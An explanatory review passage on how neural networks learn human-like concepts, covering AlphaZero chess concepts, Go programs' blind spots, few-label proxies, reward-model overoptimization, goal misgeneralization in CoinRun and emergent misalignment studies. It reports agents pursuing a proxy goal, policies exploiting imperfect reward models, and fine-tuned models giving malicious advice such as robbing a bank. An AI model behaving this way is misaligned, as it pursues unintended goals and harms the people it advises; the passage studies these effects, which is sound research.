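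For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with worse lines that its search had rejected. They assumed that some concept explained the choice, and looked for a direction v in the network's activity that was consistently higher along the chosen line. In the simplest case, they minimised

‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every move t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity after t moves of the chosen and the rejected line, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising this sum favours directions that involve few units. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed.

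This produces many candidates, some of them familiar concepts and others that apply only to a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways:

- *Teachability*. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the recommended move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions and trained it on examples of the concept. A useful concept should improve its play in new positions more than training on random positions does. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
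- *Novelty*. They tried to reconstruct each direction from the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games, and again from its activity on games between strong human players. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

AlphaZero's games may contain more for the network to represent than human games do. Over 17,184 positions of each kind, activity in one late layer varied along 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, although the boards themselves were about equally varied. The 5% difference is modest, and the number of independent directions is only a rough measure of the number of concepts.

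Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the concepts that remained. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
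| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, but the numbers are small. Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. There was no control group that took both tests without studying AlphaZero's calculations in between, so practice or easier puzzles in the second test could partly explain the improvement. But the scoring may understate what they learned, since grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

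In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square that the grandmaster would have chosen immediately. Strong players know this kind of provocation, but the queen sacrifice that follows several moves later is less familiar. The displaced pawn has left Black's king exposed, and White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop without an immediate win. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

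Another concept involved giving up material to gain space on the board. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying it but missed the move in a later puzzle, and Schut and colleagues concluded that this grandmaster had not learned the concept. They suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in priorities. Human players learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, that affect which ideas they consider. AlphaZero seems more likely to ignore such rules when a position calls for it.

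These concepts are mostly new combinations of ideas that chess players already have, which fits the natural abstraction hypothesis better than the idea that concepts suddenly become alien. By Freiesleben's definition, a concept is human if at least one person can use it and communicate about it, so a concept from AlphaZero becomes human when a grandmaster learns it. A concept would be alien in a strong sense only if people couldn't learn it.

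We can't infer from the study how many concepts of that kind AlphaZero has. The method finds only concepts that form a single direction, and the filter keeps only those that an earlier version of AlphaZero can learn from examples. A concept that failed the filter might have been familiar, useless or too complicated, so the 97.6% doesn't estimate how many concepts are alien to humans. The people in the study were also among the best players in the world, and almost everyone else may be unable to learn what they can from a few puzzles.

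AlphaZero's strength need not come from new concepts. Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of superhuman ability: more computation, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people lack. A program with entirely human concepts could beat every grandmaster by examining more positions. Performance above human level is therefore weak evidence of non-human concepts unless researchers can separate out the effect of search.

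Even learnable concepts can be too large or too numerous for a person to use. Wentworth expects that machines with enough hardware could handle abstractions that don't fit in a human brain. Larger language models already use far more neurons for each prediction than small ones. A system might therefore be hard to understand even if none of its concepts are alien.

### A human concept missing in Go

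Go programs also became much stronger than any person, but researchers found positions that the programs badly misjudge. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. When an opponent surrounded a large, ring-shaped group of a program's stones, the program could fail to detect the danger until it was too late. An amateur would see the danger, and amateurs have beaten the programs this way.

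Neither prediction fits these Go programs well. Whether a group is alive or about to die is one of the most basic concepts in Go, and the rules make it important to any player, so it is a good candidate for a natural abstraction. The programs must have had something close to this concept, or they couldn't have beaten professionals, but their version failed on an unusual shape. It also wasn't the crisp but alien concept that Olah expected past human level, because it was wrong in positions with that shape.

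A likely explanation is that such rings rarely appeared when the programs played themselves. If so, the programs had an enormous number of games but too few with these rings, much like a classifier trained on a million pictures of ducks on ponds. A program could then play better than humans on average and still have a flawed version of a simple human concept. A readout fitted and tested on ordinary games could score very well without revealing the flaw.

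### More accurate classifiers and the brain

In vision, networks may have come to match people less well as they improved. For years, networks that were better at naming objects were also better at predicting activity in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a high-level visual area. But in 2023, Drew Linsley and colleagues found that among more recent networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were worse at predicting this activity. They also relied increasingly on parts of the image other than those that drove the monkeys' neurons.

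This looks like the falling end of Olah's curve, but later results suggest that accuracy itself isn't the cause. Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate networks generally predicted brain responses better, and Raugel and colleagues found that larger networks did slightly better than smaller ones.

The studies differ in where the extra accuracy came from. Linsley and colleagues compared existing networks that varied in design and training method and had often been tuned for the best possible ImageNet score. Some of the gains from this tuning may come from cues that primates don't rely on but that help separate ImageNet's thousand labels, which include many dog breeds. In Gokce and colleagues' experiment, the extra accuracy came mostly from more images or more network capacity.

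Linsley and colleagues also removed the trade-off by training networks to classify images using the parts that people find informative. These networks were both accurate and better models of the monkeys' brains. A network can therefore classify accurately without relying on features that people don't use. But ordinary training doesn't prevent it from learning such features, and in this case correcting the problem required additional data from people.

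## What a model learns from few human labels

*Oversight data*, meaning human labels, ratings or comparisons, is expensive, so it usually makes up a tiny part of what a model learns from. Pretraining forms most of the model's concepts, and developers then use oversight data to teach the model to act on concepts such as "harmful" or "honest". If pretraining has already produced something close to the human concept, the labels only have to pick it out, which requires that no other concept fits them equally well.

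### How many labels rule out a proxy

A *proxy* is a concept that gives the same answer as the intended one in nearly every case. For "false", a proxy might be "contradicts what most web pages say". If the two disagree on a fraction d of cases, then n labels for randomly chosen cases include no disagreement at all with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ.

With d at 0.2%, this gives:

| Labels | Disagreements expected | Chance of no disagreement | Proxies left, out of 1,000 |
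|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 37% | About 370 |
| 1,500 | 3 | 5% | About 50 |
| 5,000 | 10 | Below 0.01% | Probably none |

With 500 labels, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the data contains no information about which concept people meant. In the last column, the model has 1,000 possible proxies, each of which disagrees with the intended concept on 0.2% of cases. The number of labels needed to rule them out grows only with the logarithm of the number of proxies. The rate of disagreement matters far more, since a proxy that disagrees with the concept on 0.02% of cases takes ten times as many labels to rule out as one that disagrees on 0.2%.

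A single label that contradicts a proxy may not be enough to teach a network the human category instead. If raters mislabel 1% of cases, 500 labels contain about five mistakes, and the contradicting label looks like another one. The network can also memorise that case and keep using the proxy for the rest.

The calculation assumes people label randomly chosen cases. Someone who suspects a particular proxy can look for cases where it fails, and ten of those carry as much information about it as 5,000 random ones. This works only for proxies somebody has thought of. The 0.2% rate also applies only to the kind of cases people labelled, and it could be much higher once the model is in use.

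### What breaks the tie

When two concepts fit the labels equally well, the outcome depends on what the model already represents and how it learns. A linear readout shows this most simply. Suppose the labels y are 1 or −1, and that a model represents the intended concept with strength a and a proxy with strength b, so that the two activations are ay and by. To predict the labels, the readout's weights have to satisfy w₁a + w₂b = 1. Many pairs of weights do, but a penalty on large weights favours the smallest pair:

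w₁ = a / (a² + b²), w₂ = b / (a² + b²).

The intended concept then supplies a share a²/(a² + b²) of the output. If the proxy is three times as strong as the intended concept, the proxy supplies 90% of the output and the intended concept 10%. When the two disagree, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is wrong and nearly as confident as usual. A few labeled examples where the two disagree don't necessarily reverse this, because fitting those examples takes larger weights, and the penalty on larger weights can outweigh the gain from fitting them.

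A linear classifier trained on a network's fixed features can't learn a concept that isn't linearly separable in those features, however many labels it gets. Training the whole network can make such a concept learnable, but the network may learn an easier one first. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect successful proxies to be easier to learn than the intended goal, because they use simpler features or get more frequent feedback. In one test, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network or the training method.

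### Going right instead of getting the coin

The best-known example of a wrongly broken tie comes from CoinRun, the video game researchers used to test the diversity hypothesis. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The reward was correct throughout, but when the coin was moved to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

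The earlier CoinRun agent had units that responded to coins. If these agents had such units too, they had the concept they needed but didn't use it as their goal.

The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and a higher percentage helped further. As with ducks on ponds, more levels with the coin in its usual place would have given no evidence against the rule "go right".

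The variation doesn't always have to cover every case, but how much is enough depends on the task. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed cheese randomly within a region around one corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

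An agent can have a fair success rate even if it has learned the wrong goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline that only made random rightward moves got it in 55.50%, since the coin is often on the way.

Even parts of one system can learn different proxies. Langosco and colleagues' agents had one component that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest next to the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. The component that estimated reward had learned to associate the wall with reward, while the one that chose actions had learned to keep moving right.

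### Reward models and the number of comparisons

With language models, developers often collect comparisons instead of labels. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A *reward model*, usually a pretrained language model with a single number as its output, learns to score answers so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. Developers then train another model to produce answers that score highly, or generate many answers and keep the best one.

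Collecting enough human comparisons to study this systematically would be very expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, so the models had lacked information rather than training time.

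Optimising for an imperfect reward model works at first and then backfires. For the method that keeps the best of n answers, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's (the KL divergence). The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, even though the smaller reward model's own score keeps rising. With more comparisons, the gold score was higher and the harm from over-optimising smaller.

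The earlier calculation gives one reason why optimising is risky. If a reward model greatly overrates 0.2% of answers, there is a 63% chance that a set of 500 candidates includes at least one of them, and it may well get the highest score. A disagreement too rare to appear in the labels can therefore become common in the system's output.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit depends on the number of comparisons, M. In their theory, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so a system can do no better than pick the best answer that it has information about. If the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gain is at most

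σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on the KL divergence and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore grows only with the square root of the logarithm of M. K should rise in step with log(pM), because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks over-optimising.

The test used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model trained, the best gold score it could reach fitted the predicted curve with an R² of 0.992, although a plain logarithm did nearly as well (0.990). For the two larger models, the predicted curve fitted significantly better than the logarithm. On this curve, each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the score slightly less than the one before. The trend also held when the labels were noisy enough for a third of them to change.

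The fit is close enough that the newer reward models probably had no flat stretch below 2,000 comparisons like the one Gao and colleagues found. They started from much more capable pretrained models, which may already have had a usable concept of a good answer. That would be consistent with the idea that labels mainly determine which existing concept a model uses, but the two experiments differ in many other ways.

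Both used labels from a model. The gold model and the models trained to imitate it learned from broadly similar text and may share concepts that people don't have, so real human preferences could be harder to learn than the gold model's.

### Millions of votes

The votes on public forums are a cheaper source of real human preferences. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, where one answer in each pair had more net votes than the other. They then measured how well the models predicted preferences of three kinds:

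- On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as well-written but irrelevant ones, all the models improved steadily with more data.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and coding, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones did.
- On subjective preferences, neither more data nor larger models brought a clear improvement.

Wang and colleagues think that style partly explains the last result. Raters in some of the subjective tests favour longer or richer answers, while the team's models became more neutral about style as they grew. If so, the models may have learned a reasonable concept of a good answer that differs from the raters'.

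The source of the votes mattered as well as their number. With 800,000 pairs from each forum, a model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4% on one benchmark, one trained on Reddit scored 77.0%, and one trained on Quora scored 69.0%. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 83.3%, even though the benchmark also covers chat and safety. Good mathematical answers apparently have a lot in common with other good answers.

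Training on votes first also made later human labels more effective. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 examples. The earlier training helped most when there was little preference data, with gains of over 10% on some tests. An intermediate stage like this can strengthen the relevant concept in the model before training on the scarce labels selects it.

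### When narrow training shifts a broad trait

A model trained on a few thousand examples can also learn a much broader concept than anyone intended. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this *emergent misalignment*, using "misalignment" to mean harmful behaviour rather than a mismatch between representations.

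*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single area, such as health or car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a version of GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank. Versions trained on correct advice in the same areas showed no such change. Reinforcement learning, which gives the model only a score for each answer, had a similar effect on another model, so the effect didn't require a detailed training signal.

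A model trained on bad car advice could learn the narrow concept "give wrong answers about cars" or the broad one "act like a bad character". To see which the models had learned, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text and looked for features that became more active after the harmful training. They found that ten of the 2.1 million features strongly controlled the behaviour, and that the most effective one represented a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the models given the harmful training behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar features in four open models to stories in web text about villains, domination and harmful agency.

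This fits the account of how a network chooses between concepts that match its training examples equally well. Pretraining had made a broad concept easy to use, and the narrow examples didn't rule it out. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice with several learning schedules. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved clearly better elsewhere. They tried only a limited range of schedules, so a narrow solution that is harder to reach may still exist.

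Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute that the models adopt a general persona. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they measured how far 822 test prompts were from the harmful training prompts in the original model's representation. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Telling a model to play an evil character produced no such pattern.

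The −0.73 figure was measured on groups of up to 20 prompts, at the best layer for each setting, so the distance would predict individual answers less well. Even so, the dependence on training data is hard to explain if every harmful dataset simply switches on the same persona. When Li and colleagues rewrote the training data from advice to code, or from code to advice, without changing the content, harmful answers fell by 52.5% on average. In one model, the directions for harmful behaviour learned from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those learned from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

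The two accounts are partly compatible. A persona feature can be one of the strong concepts that training selects, while the format of the data affects how strongly training selects it and which prompts show the change in behaviour. In both accounts, the model's representations before fine-tuning help determine how widely it generalises.

It is less clear how easily people can undo the change. Wang and colleagues reversed the effects of insecure code with about 200 harmless examples, which suggests that the better-behaved concept was still available. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reports a nearly immediate recovery at first, but much of it depended on differences in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. A quick recovery may therefore depend partly on superficial features of the data.

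### Probes for honesty and harm

A linear probe needs far fewer labels than retraining a model, because training it only requires finding a direction in a representation that already exists. The selection problem remains, however. As Ravfogel and colleagues argued, a model's "truth" direction may track agreement with most of its training text. A few hundred ordinary facts, such as the capitals of countries, would hardly ever distinguish such agreement from truth, because the two differ mainly on popular misconceptions. Testing the probe on more such facts wouldn't reveal the problem.

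Some probes for harm have generalised reasonably well from small datasets. Zhang and colleagues fitted probes that used a model's activity on test questions before harmful training to predict how harmful its answers would be afterwards. With sets of 320 and 1,414 questions, the probes explained 20–50% of the variation on questions left out of the fit. Li and colleagues fitted a direction to the scores for their 822 prompts. It still predicted changes in harmfulness fairly well when they paraphrased the prompts or added random tokens. Neither plain distance nor a supposedly general direction for misalignment did this reliably.

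A direction that works for one source of harm can fail badly on another. Removing the direction for harmful behaviour from a model trained on bad medical advice made it behave better, as expected. Removing the direction that Li and colleagues had found in a model trained on insecure code made it behave significantly worse. Someone with only a few labels would do better to spread them over several kinds of harm than to collect more of one kind.

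These harm scores also came from language models. When Li and colleagues checked 200 answers, the model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with a human's, so a probe can predict the model's scores well and still miss part of what people mean by "harmful".

### Changing the representation with human judgements

If the strength of a concept helps decide whether labels select it, one remedy is to change the strengths. The linear transformation that Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted to the THINGS odd-one-out judgements does this. Each vector x becomes Wx, and they chose the matrix W to minimise

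−(1/n) Σ log P(the human choice) + λ‖W‖²,

where the sum is over n judgements, P is the probability that the transformed similarities give to the choice people made, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The transformation can strengthen a direction that people care about and weaken others, but it can't add information that the network lacks.

The same W, without refitting, substantially improved the match with human similarity in both collections where other people had arranged pictures on a screen. The pictures, the people and the task were all different, so W must have captured something fairly general about how people see objects.

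The transformation still didn't bring the networks up to the human ceiling, and networks that matched people poorly beforehand also tended to do worse afterwards. The transformation therefore makes better use of what pretraining provides, but it doesn't replace good pretraining.

### AligNet

The THINGS judgements cover only 1,854 pictures, which is very little for retraining a large network. Muttenthaler and colleagues addressed this with *AligNet*, a method that spreads the judgements to many more pictures through a teacher model. Google DeepMind (2025) announced its publication in *Nature* in November 2025. It works as follows:

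1. Fit a linear transformation to the vectors of a large image network, so that it predicts the human choices and how uncertain people were about them. The penalty keeps the transformation close to a uniform rescaling, which preserves fine distinctions that the network already makes.
2. Run the ImageNet photographs through this teacher and sort them into broad clusters.
3. Form sets of three photographs, two from one cluster and one from another, and record how probable the teacher considers each possible answer.
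4. Train another network, the student, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights.

The probabilities carry more information than the answers alone because they also show how hard each choice was. For example, hypothetical probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 would indicate an easy choice, and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 a hard one.

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new judgements from 473 people at three levels of abstraction:

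| Comparison | Match with people before | Match after AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The models can agree with people more than people agree with each other because the models have to predict the majority's answer, and individuals often differ from it. Agreement improved most on broad comparisons, where the original networks were weakest. The students also became less certain on questions that took people longer to answer. For broad comparisons, the correlation between the students' uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

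AligNet also helped networks learn from very few labels. With one labelled picture per class, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and in one case it became 2.7 times as high. One would expect this if human judgements strengthen the concepts that labels usually refer to.

However, the only human information in the teacher's answers comes from the THINGS judgements, so if the teacher misjudges a kind of object that THINGS doesn't cover, the student will learn the mistake. Some of the gain in accuracy might also come from learning from a strong network, whether or not it is human-like. The evidence on similarity is stronger, because where AligNet and a comparison model without the human alignment disagreed, every participant in a further test agreed with AligNet more often.

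### Do human-like networks learn as people do?

AligNet's one-shot tests measured whether networks learned the right classes, but not whether they learned them as people do. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared people and networks trial by trial. In one task, 91 people sorted 120 pictures from THINGS into two groups, with feedback after every choice. A hidden rule assigned each picture to a group by how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the other task, 82 people chose between two pictures for a reward that depended on the same properties.

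For each of 86 pretrained models, the researchers fitted a linear readout to the pictures that a person had seen so far and used it to predict that person's next choice. They scored the predictions by

1 − L_model/L_random,

where L is the error of the model's predictions and of random ones. A score of 0 means no better than chance.

All but one of the models beat chance, and versions of CLIP did best. Among the image models, those trained on more pictures predicted people's choices better (a rank correlation of 0.52), and so did larger ones (0.48). Muttenthaler and colleagues had found that size didn't affect how well models matched people's similarity judgements, and Demircan and colleagues suggest that their tasks require more of a representation. But the models with the most training pictures also tended to have different training objectives from the others, so these correlations don't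 isolate the effect of data.

CLIP's advantage didn't come only from its data. Among networks of the same size trained on the same 15 million captioned pictures, those that learned to match pictures with captions predicted people's choices better than those that learned from the pictures alone. The comparison isn't perfectly even, though, because captions give extra information about each picture.

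The researchers also tested three methods that use human data to make networks more human-like, and none of them helped consistently:

- *DreamSim*, which fits networks to human similarity judgements of synthetic images, made the predictions worse.
- *gLocal*, a forerunner of AligNet that also uses the THINGS judgements, helped some networks but not others.
- *Harmonization*, which trains networks to use the parts of a picture that people find important, also had mixed results.

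gLocal and Harmonization did improve accuracy on the tasks themselves, on average. Human data can therefore help a network learn a category from few examples without making it learn more as people do. The result for gLocal may also be too favourable, because the hidden rules came from the same THINGS judgements that the method had used.

Different tests of human-likeness can also conflict. Networks that scored higher on these learning tasks tended to have higher untransformed odd-one-out accuracy (correlation 0.54), but they tended to agree less with people about which parts of a picture matter (correlation −0.48). Training on one kind of human judgement may therefore strengthen the wrong distinctions for a task that depends on another kind.

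### From objects to moral and social concepts

Nearly all the evidence for repairing representations comes from pictures of objects, and several of its advantages disappear with concepts such as "honest" or "harmful".

People can usually tell what a photograph shows, so they can label a duck in a forest correctly even if the background suggests another animal. But someone who reads a persuasive, false answer may rate it as honest. Whenever actual honesty and the proxy "seems honest to the rater" disagree, the label supports the proxy. More labels of the same kind then reinforce the wrong concept, and the calculation of how many labels rule out a proxy no longer applies. The experiments with gold reward models leave this problem out, since the gold model's judgement is correct by definition. To correct for it, raters would need better information, for example by having time to check sources.

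Researchers can average people's judgements of objects and treat the result as the human answer, although Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that representations may vary between individuals and cultures. But when two groups disagree about whether a joke is harmful, the average may be a view that nobody holds. Aouad and colleagues' theory allows for noisy comparisons but assumes there is a single true score behind them. More comparisons can't settle a disagreement about values, so developers have to decide whose judgements count.

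Context also matters more for concepts such as lying and harm than for the similarity of objects. AligNet treats the similarity of two pictures as fixed, which is a simplification even for objects. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believed, and whether advice is harmful depends on who will follow it. If the labelled examples leave this information out, a model can't learn the intended concept from them.

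Finally, moral concepts have no equivalent of THINGS, a set of examples that covers the whole range fairly evenly. Wentworth doubts that human values are natural abstractions, even if the things people value are. If he is right, such a set might be hard to construct. AligNet could extend judgements about 1,854 objects to a million photographs because the teacher already represented most everyday things well. If a language model partly confuses honesty with agreeing with its training text, a teacher built from that model would repeat the confusion in its labels.
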